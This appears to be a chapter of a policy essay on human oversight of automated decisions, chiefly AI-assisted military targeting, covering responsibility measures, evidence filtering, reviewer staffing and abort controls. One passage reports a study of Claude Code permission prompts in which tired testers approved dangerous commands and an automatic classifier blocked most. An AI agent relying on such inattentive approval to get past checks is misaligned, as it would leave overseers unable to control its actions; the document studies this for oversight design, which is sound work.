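In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam objected that Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a "nondecision" suggests things researchers may have overlooked but isn't useful for analysis, and that the ordinary study of decisions can supply everything it demands. This is a reasonable complaint about town politics, where it can be hard to prove that somebody kept an issue from arising. It has less force against software, because a filter removes particular items at a particular time under rules that somebody wrote. If the organisation keeps a record, an auditor can count what the filter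 removed and treat each rule as a decision that someone is responsible for.

### How much of the choice is left

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much of a decision the supervisor makes. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing among 200 equally likely options takes log₂(200), or 7.6 bits. If the machine narrows the 200 options to 3, it settles about 6 of those bits, and the supervisor settles the remaining log₂(3), or 1.6 bits, which is about 21% of the total.

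This assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to take any of the three. If they take the first option 95% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, anyone who has seen the list can nearly always predict the result. The supervisor's choice is then worth:

−0.95 log₂(0.95) − 2 × 0.025 log₂(0.025) ≈ 0.34 bits

That is about 4% of 7.6 bits, although the supervisor has the same three buttons as before.

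The result depends on what counts as an option. If 190 of the 200 options were useless, such as strikes on empty fields, the real choice was among 10, which is 3.3 bits. A supervisor who was equally likely to pick any of three of those 10 would settle 48% of that choice. An organisation can therefore make its supervisors look weaker or stronger by changing which options it counts, so it should fix the list of realistic options before calculating the result.

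Bits also don't measure what is at stake. Choosing between two roads for a convoy and choosing whether to bomb a house each count as one bit if both options are equally likely. The calculation can show that a supervisor has little influence, but somebody still has to judge whether the choice left to the supervisor is the one that matters.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility

The calculation above is a special case of a more general measure. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the part of the outcome that the machine's behaviour does not explain. They mean the person's influence on what happens, as distinct from blame or legal liability. The formula is:

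responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the action that finally takes place. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the data the machine acquired, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selected. *H* stands for entropy, the uncertainty about something measured in bits:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible action, and the vertical bar means "once we know". The top of the fraction is the uncertainty left about the action once we know everything the machine did. Responsibility is 0 if the machine's variables fully determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

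Suppose software labels half of all vehicles as launchers, and a reviewer agrees with its label in 95 of 100 cases, whichever label it gives. Before the label is known, the reviewer's decision is equally likely to go either way, which is one bit of uncertainty. Once the label is known, 0.29 bits remain, so the reviewer's responsibility is 29%. If the reviewer agrees in 99 of 100 cases, responsibility falls to 8%.

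Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and lets an operator decide whether to engage. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, has independent information and shares its designers' priorities. Under these assumptions, the operator's responsibility depends mostly on who is better at telling targets from non-targets. It falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of that ability, is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when the machine's sensitivity is more than triple.

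Whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop makes no difference in this model, because they receive the same information either way. But the model does not include time, and an operator on the loop may have only seconds to object.

The operator's responsibility rises when the operator and the designers weigh mistakes differently. In one example, where the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility is less than 10% when both use similar thresholds, but 40% to 50% when the thresholds are far apart. An operator who considers a civilian death much worse than the designers did has good reason to depart from the machine's advice, even if the machine is more sensitive.

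### What happened when people used it

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller. A red or green light showed whether a classification system had classified the item as defective, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Each student worked through 100 items with a fairly poor system and 100 with a good one. Defective and intact items were easy to tell apart by height for half of the students and hard for the others.

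| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the broad pattern well, except for students who had poor information and a good system. They should have followed the light almost every time, but they relied heavily on their own eyes. Their sensitivity with the system's help was 2.0, while the system's alone was 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light.

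A second experiment with 30 students produced the same discrepancy: their predicted responsibility was 12%, but their measured responsibility was 43%. These students also used an equally sensitive system that rarely missed a defect but raised many false alarms. As the model predicted, they relied on it much less, and their responsibility rose to 85%, against a prediction of 73%. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98 across the six combinations in the two experiments. This is good evidence that the formula describes simple tasks, but the students judged a single visible feature, and nobody had removed evidence from their screens.

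The measure's main limit is that it counts influence whether or not that influence improves the results. The students with poor information had more influence than they should have had, and it made the results worse. In the extreme case, a supervisor who flips a coin scores 100%, because the coin is independent of the machine. In the example with three options, someone who picks among them at random gets the full 21%.

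The problem is greatest when everything the supervisor knows comes through the machine. The formula attributes the machine's data and analysis to the machine. Any remaining variation must come from the supervisor's own knowledge and values or from inconsistency, and the score does not show which. The score is therefore a useful warning when it is low, because the supervisor is changing little, but it does not prove that they exercise control when it is high.

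Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, partly address this with a separate score for how reasonable a single choice was:

reasonableness = *e*^*U*(*x*) / *e*^*U*(*x*\*)

*U*(*x*) is the expected value of the action the person chose, and *U*(*x*\*) is the expected value of the best available action. The best choice scores 100%, and one that is one unit worse scores 37%. Someone who decides by flipping coins would have high responsibility but often score low on reasonableness. The scale is arbitrary. If an investigator doubles all the values, the score for the same choice falls from 37% to 14%, so an organisation would have to settle the scale before an incident.

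The score is also based only on the information the person had at the time. A supervisor who approves a strike because every item on the screen supports it can score 100%, even if the software removed the item that would have stopped them.

### Errors that leave no sign on the screen

Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 12 are mistakes. In 4 of the 12, something on the screen contradicts the recommendation. In the other 8, the system filtered out the evidence that would have revealed the mistake, such as a fuel receipt showing that the targeted lorry belongs to a dairy. A supervisor who reads everything on the screen correctly will catch the 4 but approve the other 8, because nothing they can see suggests an error.

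More time or training doesn't help the supervisor catch those 8 mistakes if they use it to study the same screen. General suspicion doesn't help much either. If the supervisor rejects one in ten of the 96 remaining recommendations at random, they will stop fewer than one of the 8 mistakes on average, along with about nine sound strikes.

A filter may drop the evidence that matters most. This one is designed to find signs of a rocket launcher, so it can discard a milk delivery or a fuel receipt as noise. If the filter keeps 95% of the items that support a recommendation but only 60% of those that contradict it, cases will usually look stronger on the screen than in the full file.

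Filtering can begin before the software runs. In Minab, an analyst's note about the school never reached the official target database. A summary can also leave out important evidence at the end of the process. For example, it might reduce 40 reports on a lorry to the statement that its movements are "consistent with military supply" and omit the report that the lorry stopped at a dairy.

### When narrowing improves decisions

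Removing options can also help. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people to play a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire in one burning square, while the other burning squares may set their neighbours alight. The score is the number of healthy squares left when the fire is over.

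An AI agent trained on the game rated every burning square. The software then faded out the lower-rated squares, and the player had to choose from the rest. A number, ε, controlled how many remained. The software rescaled the ratings so that the best square scored 1 and the worst scored 0, and kept the squares within ε of the best. It also gave the ratings of all but the best square a small random boost, so that average results would change smoothly with ε. At ε = 1 the player could choose any burning square, while at ε close to 0 few squares remained besides the AI's first choice.

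With the best setting, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people who played without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone, and both differences were statistically significant. The game counts squares that catch fire as losses, so if unaided players lose 100 units of forest, the AI alone loses about 72 and players with narrowed choices lose about 70. The AI therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the players also contributed.

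Straitouri and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on classification, in which software gave experts a short list of possible answers. With the list, the experts were more accurate than either they or the software were alone. The approach is attractive because experts don't have to decide each time whether to follow a single recommendation, which people do badly.

In the fire game, narrowing worked partly because the AI was much better than unaided players, so most of the squares it removed were poor choices. The players could also still see the whole map, including the faded squares, so the software restricted what they could do without hiding evidence from them. A supervisor reading a target file that has lost its fuel receipt cannot see the missing evidence.

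The researchers also had a clear result for every game and collected 400 games at each setting. Their search method tries settings across the whole range, drops the parts that do clearly worse and searches the rest more closely. It found the best setting in the recorded data, although the run they illustrate was allowed up to 30,000 games. An army can't repeat a strike thousands of times with longer and shorter lists of targets, and it may never learn whether some of the people it killed were combatants.

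Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game, used the same ε in every situation and aimed for the best average result. They say high-stakes uses would have to account for safety and fairness. An average can hide a rare disaster, since a filter that helps slightly in 99 cases and blocks the only acceptable option in the hundredth may still improve the average.

The players also could not select a faded square, so they could not override the machine's choice of what to fade. That restriction is harmless in a game, but a supervisor of real strikes or detentions needs the power to override. The supervisor could still start with a short list, as long as they can open the full list and choose from it.

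### Ways to recover discarded evidence

An organisation that has to filter can try five remedies. The fire game provides some support for one of them, adjusting the filter. The argument for the other four is based on how filters fail, so an organisation that adopts one should measure whether it works.

| Remedy | Effect on the 8 hidden errors | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
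| Log of rejected options, with reasons | None until somebody reads it | Reasoning; an auditor cannot study the filter without one | Little storage, much reading |
| Random samples of discarded items | Estimates how many there are, usually after the decision | Statistical reasoning | Hours of skilled review |
| Strongest contrary evidence first | Exposes an error if the software still holds the item and recognises its importance | Reasoning; needs a trial | One or two lines on the screen |
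| Adjustable filter | Exposes an error if a wider setting lets the item through | One large experiment, on options in a game | Many trials with known results |
| Human judgment before the recommendation | Exposes an error if the person has a separate source | Reasoning; needs a trial | Extra time for every case |

A log should record what the filter removed, which rule removed it and who approved that rule. It should give reasons that somebody can check, such as "score 79, limit 80" rather than "not relevant". If the system discards 197 options for each of 40 decisions a day, the log gains 7,880 entries daily. Nobody will read them all, but an auditor can take samples, and an investigator can find a discarded fuel receipt after a mistaken strike.

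Those samples should consist of whole cases. Suppose the filter discards 500 items from each of 100 cases, and in 8 of the cases one discarded item is decisive. An auditor who draws 50 items at random from the 50,000 has less than a 1% chance of finding any of the 8. If the auditor instead picks 50 cases at random and reads everything the filter removed from them, the chance of finding at least one is more than 98%. At 20 minutes a case, the reading takes about 17 hours.

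Finding rarer errors takes a larger sample. If the filter drops a decisive item in 1% of cases, a reviewer needs to check about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of finding one where it did. The reviewer must also be able to recognise a decisive item, which may require information from outside the system, such as from a phone call to the dairy.

Of the remedies that can change the decision while the supervisor is making it, showing the strongest contrary evidence first takes the least effort. But if the same software chooses that evidence, it may overlook the same items as before. A second program or a person assigned to find reasons against the strike would be more likely to notice the receipt. The screen should show the receipt itself, because a fluent argument against the strike could mislead the supervisor as easily as one in its favour. If the search finds nothing, the screen should list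 what it covered, so that the supervisor can see whether it included the fuel records.

An adjustable filter may be one that the organisation tunes or one that the supervisor widens in a particular case. Straitouri and colleagues tested only the first kind, at a total cost of £5,280. Testing with real analysts would cost far more, and their cases may not have a known answer. A "show more" button is much cheaper, but the supervisor has no particular reason to press it in the 8 hidden cases. The system should therefore widen the list automatically in some randomly chosen cases, and whenever a mistake could get someone killed or imprisoned.

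The last remedy is to have the supervisor record a judgment before the recommendation appears. This addresses Wood's concern about analysts who see the software's answer before they have formed a view. It can also reveal when a supervisor is deferring to the software. If a supervisor initially rejects 15 of 100 strikes and then approves 14 of those after seeing the recommendation, somebody should find out whether the software gave them new facts or just a different answer. But a first judgment based on the same filtered file still depends on what the filter left in, even though it is independent of the recommendation.

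Colonel Meyer's brigade could sensibly start with a log and a weekly sample of 50 nominated vehicles, which would show how often the filter hides something decisive. Reviewers could see the strongest contrary item for every vehicle from the first day. Early judgments take longer, so the brigade could reserve them for vehicles near homes and give the reviewer the raw video along with the file. If the first sample contains four cases like the dairy lorry, the colonel has grounds to suspend the approval until someone changes the filter, even if the reviewers made no mistakes with what they saw.

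## Giving the supervisor enough time to judge

Opening the raw video, looking for contrary evidence and writing down an early judgment all take time, and an organisation can calculate how much. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each takes 30 minutes to judge, the reviews take 500 hours, which requires about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. With only ten reviewers, each recommendation gets less than five minutes. At that pace, they have to skip most of the checks, even if the rules require careful review.

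### Finding the time a judgment needs

An organisation should base the 30 minutes on measurement. It can list the checks that might change the decision and time trained people as they carry them out on realistic cases. The list below is an invented example for a lorry in the brigade's valley.

| Check | Minutes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the summary and open the original items | 3 | The reviewer judges the software's wording instead of the evidence |
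| Watch this morning's video | 7 | The "launch tubes" are drainpipes |
| Compare the 2021 map with a recent photograph | 6 | A building nearby has become a school |
| Trace the informant's report | 5 | Two items that look independent share a source |
| Find out who is nearby now and who will be there at the time of the strike | 6 | The clinic opens at eight |
| Decide and write a line of reasons | 3 | Nobody can tell later what the reviewer considered |

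Working time differs from elapsed time. Asking for a new photograph may take the reviewer one minute and the drone two hours. Only the minute counts when working out how many reviewers are needed, but the photograph has to arrive before the lorry drives away. If the lorry will leave in 20 minutes, extra reviewers can share the other checks but can't get the photograph sooner, so the commander must strike without it or let the lorry go.

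The organisation can test whether the checks are good enough by giving reviewers a set of cases containing 20 known errors, with different time limits. Timing the checks alone would not show this. Suppose reviewers catch 4 errors at five minutes a case, 12 at fifteen, 17 at thirty and still 17 at sixty. Half an hour is then about right, and cutting it to fifteen minutes would let five more errors through. Reviewers should do some of these cases at the end of a shift, when they are tired.

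### From minutes to people

The general formula is:

people needed = *N* × *t* / *h*

*N* is the number of recommendations a day, *t* is the hours each one needs, and *h* is the hours a person spends reviewing in a day. If *h* is 8, reviewing 1,000 half-hour cases a day takes 63 people. If meals, briefings and shift handovers reduce *h* to 6, the organisation needs 84 people on duty each day. To cover all seven days with people who each work five, it needs 117 on the payroll. A second independent check of every case would double that to 234.

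Review times that average 30 minutes can also vary widely. For example, 900 of 1,000 cases might take ten minutes each and the other 100 three and a half hours each. A manager who allots half an hour to every case would give most of them too much time and the hard ones far too little.

Reviewers can also run short of time when many cases arrive at once, even if the office has enough staff on average. Suppose 63 people work in three shifts, so that 21 are on duty at any moment and together finish 42 cases an hour. That is just enough for 1,000 cases spread evenly over a day. If 500 arrive within four hours, the reviewers finish 168 and leave 332 waiting. They could clear the backlog overnight, but many of the lorries would have moved by then. The pressure to speed up is therefore strongest when the work is most urgent.

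### Maven in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran reached this pace in its first 24 hours, when US forces hit 1,000 targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said the effort was nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

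The military relied on the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications on a single map, labels possible targets and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are the software's processing capacity, not the number of strikes. Reviewing 5,000 targets in a day at 30 minutes each would take 313 people working eight-hour shifts.

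Armies want such software partly because it lets them use fewer people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If each decision took half an hour to review, 500 people would have to be reviewing at once.

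CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, which is plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. On a ten-hour job, that left 18 minutes for analysis. If software collected the same data in ten minutes, an analyst could think for a full hour and still finish in 70 minutes instead of ten hours. But commanders decide whether to use the saved hours for thinking or for more targets, and a cell that shrinks from 2,000 people to 20 has far fewer hours for either.

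Little is known about what reviewers did in Iran. In a video reported by DefenseScoop, Cooper said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools turned hours or days of work into seconds. He did not say how long the final decision took. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight remains unclear. Manson describes an army artillery targeter, not necessarily in Iran, who began as a sceptic and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. One man's experience cannot establish how a whole command works, but the staffing sum would lead us to expect it in a small cell with a long list.

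### Why hours divided by targets can mislead

At 1,000 strikes a day, a command with 63 trained reviewers, or 117 for a continuous operation, could give each target half an hour of review. This staffing calculation doesn't support the claim in a Responsible Statecraft essay that humans simply cannot verify enough targets at that rate. Outsiders don't know how many reviewers Central Command had.

The targeting process has many stages before the day of the strike, but the claim also assumes that all the checking happened on that day. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike, and planners later turn the database into a war plan. Much of this can happen months or years before a war. Albergotti adds that military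 lawyers scrutinise Central Command's standing target list.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 targets are fixed sites that analysts have already examined, and each needs only a ten-minute check for changes. The other 300 are new and need an hour each. The day's work is then about 417 hours, or about 52 people working eight-hour shifts. The average is 25 minutes per target, which is more than a fixed site needs and less than a new target needs.

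It is uncertain how many targets in Iran were of each kind. Manson thought many might be moving or might not have been chosen beforehand (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to a Washington Post account in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the designated targets were mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If so, the earlier preparation would have covered a shrinking share of the later strikes.

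Preparation also goes stale, as it did in Minab. Hours spent years earlier count only if somebody has since confirmed the facts that matter.

Defense One takes the Minab strike as a sign that targeting moved too fast for verification to keep up. That may be right, but a missed check alone does not prove that the people responsible had no time for it. Officials had years to correct the database entry for the school. To find out whether haste was the cause, an auditor should ask when analysts prepared each target, when someone last confirmed its key facts, and how long the final review lasted.

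Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them came from the Pentagon or Palantir, which hold the records of how long reviewers take.

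One witness, Steven Feldstein of Carnegie, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and that this will lead to mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, was more concerned that nobody checks results after a strike. Without these checks, a military cannot tell whether its new tools have made errors more or less common. By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab.

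### When approval becomes a habit

Civilian reviewers can work even faster. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each case had taken five minutes. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients in California sued the company that July.

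Here too, the average doesn't show how the time was spent. A doctor who studies one file for two minutes and signs 99 others without reading them also averages 1.2 seconds. However the time was divided, almost no claim can have received an individual medical judgment at that rate. Even the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described for each name on Lavender's list was nearly 17 times as long.

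People stop looking even when they have enough time. Good evidence comes from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

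A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a controlled study. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it.

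Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could a difference in who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly may be the most likely to get that far. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a company's real database might do better.

An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had stopped. Together, the classifier and the testers would have blocked 943, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. Anthropic, which was promoting the classifier as a replacement for these requests, chose the dangerous commands in the test. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of relying on a tired person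 behind an automatic filter as the final safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflected taste more than safety, but a plan at least gives the user something to think about. An organisation may get more judgment from a supervisor who makes five substantial decisions a day than from one who makes 200 small ones, provided that each of the five requests states clearly what approval would allow.

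Psychologists distinguish habitual approval from vigilance decline, in which a person watching for rare events notices fewer of them over time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report occasional double steps. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) links boredom and disengagement to mind-wandering and reduced effort. A guard watching a quiet screen is at risk of vigilance decline, whereas an official clicking through requests is busy all day but has learned that the answer is nearly always yes.

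More time per case will not fix boredom or habitual approval. Shorter shifts of watching and changes of task may help with boredom. For habitual approval, it is better to remove the requests that never need a person, so that the remaining ones deserve attention. Some Claude Code users removed requests indiscriminately, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off.

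### How few seconds are too few

Proposals for better oversight often call for "sufficient" time without saying how much. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, for instance, says commanders should have enough time, training and authority to evaluate a recommendation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and some defensive systems would be exempt.

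The number comes mainly from experiments on drivers retaking control of an automated car. According to the summary in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation. More time improved their understanding up to about seven seconds, but made little difference after that. Waiting also has drawbacks. ARI points to combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to identify forces correctly.

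A driver, however, only has to work out what is happening on the road ahead. Someone approving a strike on a building may need to know who owns the building, whether the evidence is current and when the people inside will leave. They can't learn any of that by looking at a screen for seven seconds. With a minimum of five seconds per target, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 84 minutes.

ARI presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders can raise, and acknowledges that this minimum might not have prevented the error it uses as an example. In that case, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operator of an American Patriot missile battery had less than ten seconds before the system shot down a British Tornado jet. The minimum would be most useful for preventing one-second approvals, but it would be harmful if an army treated compliance with it as proof that the supervisor had exercised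 judgment.

### Move the judgment earlier, or slow the machine?

Summers argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight while they use AI targeting at machine speed. Summers wants them to redesign oversight. Allied governments would agree now on which judgments must stay human, and would use AI to improve scrutiny as well as to find targets.

Devitt proposes one such redesign, based on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A military "advance control directive" would set out what an autonomous system may do, and the people who wrote it would answer for the results. They would first watch the system in simulation, slowed down so that they could work through each decision, or sped up if the system normally patrols the ocean for months. Devitt argues that training can speed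 up reflexes but not careful reflection, so people should reflect before they are under time pressure.

The medical comparison has limits. Unlike a patient's directive, which concerns the patient's own body, a commander's directive concerns other people's lives. The weapon also applies it without the interpretation that a doctor or relative can provide at the bedside if something unexpected happens. The commander's directive covers only the situations its writers thought of, and possible situations are easier to list in some places than others. Manson describes planners who would accept less precise algorithms in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave, but a city contains far more that a planner might fail to imagine.

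People who want to limit the pace doubt that speed is worth its drawbacks. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and were surprised when the war in Iran did not go as they expected. But ARI concedes that a country that delayed its weapons by even five seconds would be at a disadvantage against an enemy that did not.

Asking who set the deadline makes the dispute easier to settle in each case. A rocket heading for a base leaves only seconds to respond, and no policy can change that. People therefore have to decide in advance what the interceptor may shoot at, and even ARI would exempt it from any delay. But an army that strikes 1,000 targets in a day has chosen that number. Some of those targets are urgent, such as air defences that could shoot down the army's pilots. Striking a warehouse that has stood in the same place for ten years can usually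 wait until someone has looked at a new photograph.

Insurers, benefits offices and immigration departments also set most of their own deadlines, so they have a weaker case for making decisions at machine speed. But an applicant who waits four months for a careful decision may lose their home, so these organisations should consider the harm delay causes when they decide how many people to hire.

### Comparing the choices

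An organisation whose reviewers are short of time has five options, which it can combine. The table applies each to the office with ten reviewers, 80 hours of reviewing time and 1,000 recommendations a day.

| Choice | Result in this office | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | 53 more people restore 30 minutes per case | Steady, predictable work | Training takes time, and extra people cannot find evidence that no one shows them |
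| Fewer cases | 160 cases get 30 minutes each; the other 840 wait or lapse | Cases where waiting does little harm | Real targets escape and people with valid claims wait |
| Triage by harm | The 100 gravest cases get 30 minutes; the other 900 get two | Cases where reliable facts reveal the likely harm | A wrong record can put a grave case in the quick pile |
| Minimum review time | At a five-minute minimum, 960 cases fit; at 30 minutes, 160 | Offices where people click through in seconds | A reviewer can wait without thinking |
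| Advance limits | Reviewing hours go into setting and testing the limits | Incoming missiles; areas without civilians | The facts behind the limits change |

Triage looks like the best compromise, since supervisors spend the most time on cases where a mistake would do the most damage. But the organisation has to know which cases those are. The Minab database described a school as part of a naval base, so software that sorted targets by expected civilian deaths might have sent it for a quick check. The sorting rule should therefore also send a case for full review if its key evidence is old or comes from a single source. If two minutes is too short to find an error in the 900 cases that get a quick check, the organisation should treat them as automated decisions and set limits on them accordingly.

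Every option also needs a rule for cases that run out of time. If silence counts as approval, a backlog turns into a batch of unexamined decisions. An unreviewed strike should lapse. In a benefits office, it may be safer to keep paying the claimant until someone has read the file. (How long a person needs to halt an action that has already begun is a separate calculation.)

In Colonel Meyer's brigade, 40 nominations a day, the limit, would take 20 hours to review. Two reviewers with six usable hours each can properly judge 24. The colonel could find two more reviewers, or lower the limit to 24 and write it into the authorisation. If the colonel did neither, each review would have to be cut to 18 minutes, and the reviewers would have to decide for themselves which checks to leave out for each lorry.

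## Stopping a system that is already acting

A reviewer who runs out of time can let an unexamined strike lapse, because nothing has happened yet. Once a system has begun to act, doing nothing lets it finish. Suppose Colonel Meyer's brigade has sent an armed drone to attack one of the lorries, and a minibus pulls up beside the lorry as the drone approaches. Stopping the attack takes five things:

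- **A visible sign of trouble.** The minibus appears on the operator's screen.
- **A person free to act.** The operator is not busy with another drone and doesn't need a superior's permission.
- **A command that reaches the drone.** The radio link still works when the drone drops behind a hill.
- **A machine that responds.** The drone breaks off whatever its targeting software has concluded about the lorry.
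- **A safe state.** The drone has enough fuel to climb away and circle, or an empty field to come down in.

If one of these is missing, the other four don't help. Stop drills need to cover all five, because testing only the button tells an organisation very little about whether the system will stop.

### Four ways to stop

"Stop" can mean several things, and a supervisor in a hurry needs to know which one the button does.

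| Type of stop | Armed drone | Benefits software | What someone must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Circles and waits | Holds all new decisions for an hour | Decide when it resumes |
| Aborting one action | Breaks off this attack but may begin another | Cancels one cut to a family's payments | Check whether the same fault affects the next case |
| Taking over by hand | The operator flies it | A caseworker decides the claim | Keep control, with up-to-date information |
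| Deactivation | Lands and disarms | The office switches the software off | Find another way to do the work |

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. Interrupting a process takes the least, and taking detailed control takes more. Changing the system's data, rules or thresholds takes still more, because the person has to predict the effects. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan, not from experiments. It still suggests that a sensible layout for emergencies would put the pause control within the supervisor's immediate reach and the threshold settings elsewhere.

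The designer must also choose how a pause ends. Herrmann describes lorry drivers who switch off their automatic braking near motorway slip roads, where cars that cut in can trigger it needlessly. Some then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that interrupts the braking system for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it is back on. This works well when the system is safer on than off, but if the system is faulty, a pause that ends automatically brings the danger back.

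### A time budget

Suppose the drone can no longer turn away 60 seconds after the minibus arrives.

| Step | Seconds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the minibus | 10 | 10 |
| Understanding what it means for the attack | 20 | 30 |
| Deciding to abort | 5 | 35 |
| Transmitting the command | 10 | 45 |
| Breaking off the attack | 5 | 50 |
| Margin | 10 | 60 |

The last two actions take 15 seconds, so the operator has to decide by the 45th second. A countdown on the screen should end then, because pressing the button at 50 seconds won't stop the drone from striking.

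If a second drone raises an alarm at the same moment, the operator notices both after 10 seconds but can think about only one at a time. The operator takes 25 seconds to understand and decide the first case, and only then turns to the second. The second abort is complete after 75 seconds, which is 15 seconds too late.

In this example, the supervisor can't respond in time to an alarm that comes less than 15 seconds after another. If alarms arrive at random, averaging six an hour, about 2.5% of them will be followed that closely by another. At 60 an hour, the share is about 22%. Real alarms often cluster more than random ones would, because one fault can set off several at once.

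A second operator would solve the problem, and changing the order of the steps might too. If pausing does no harm, the operator can pause both drones on seeing the alarms and work out what is happening afterwards. If each decision takes five seconds, the first drone breaks off after 30 seconds and the second after 35. The strongest practical argument for a pause that does little harm is that the slowest step, working out what is happening, no longer delays the stop.

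The budget should use slow response times, not average ones. If understanding takes 20 seconds on average but 40 seconds in one case in ten, the operator will be too late in at least a tenth of cases, even when there is only one alarm.

### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot system fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that operators are in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. In both modes, they can abort a missile in flight.

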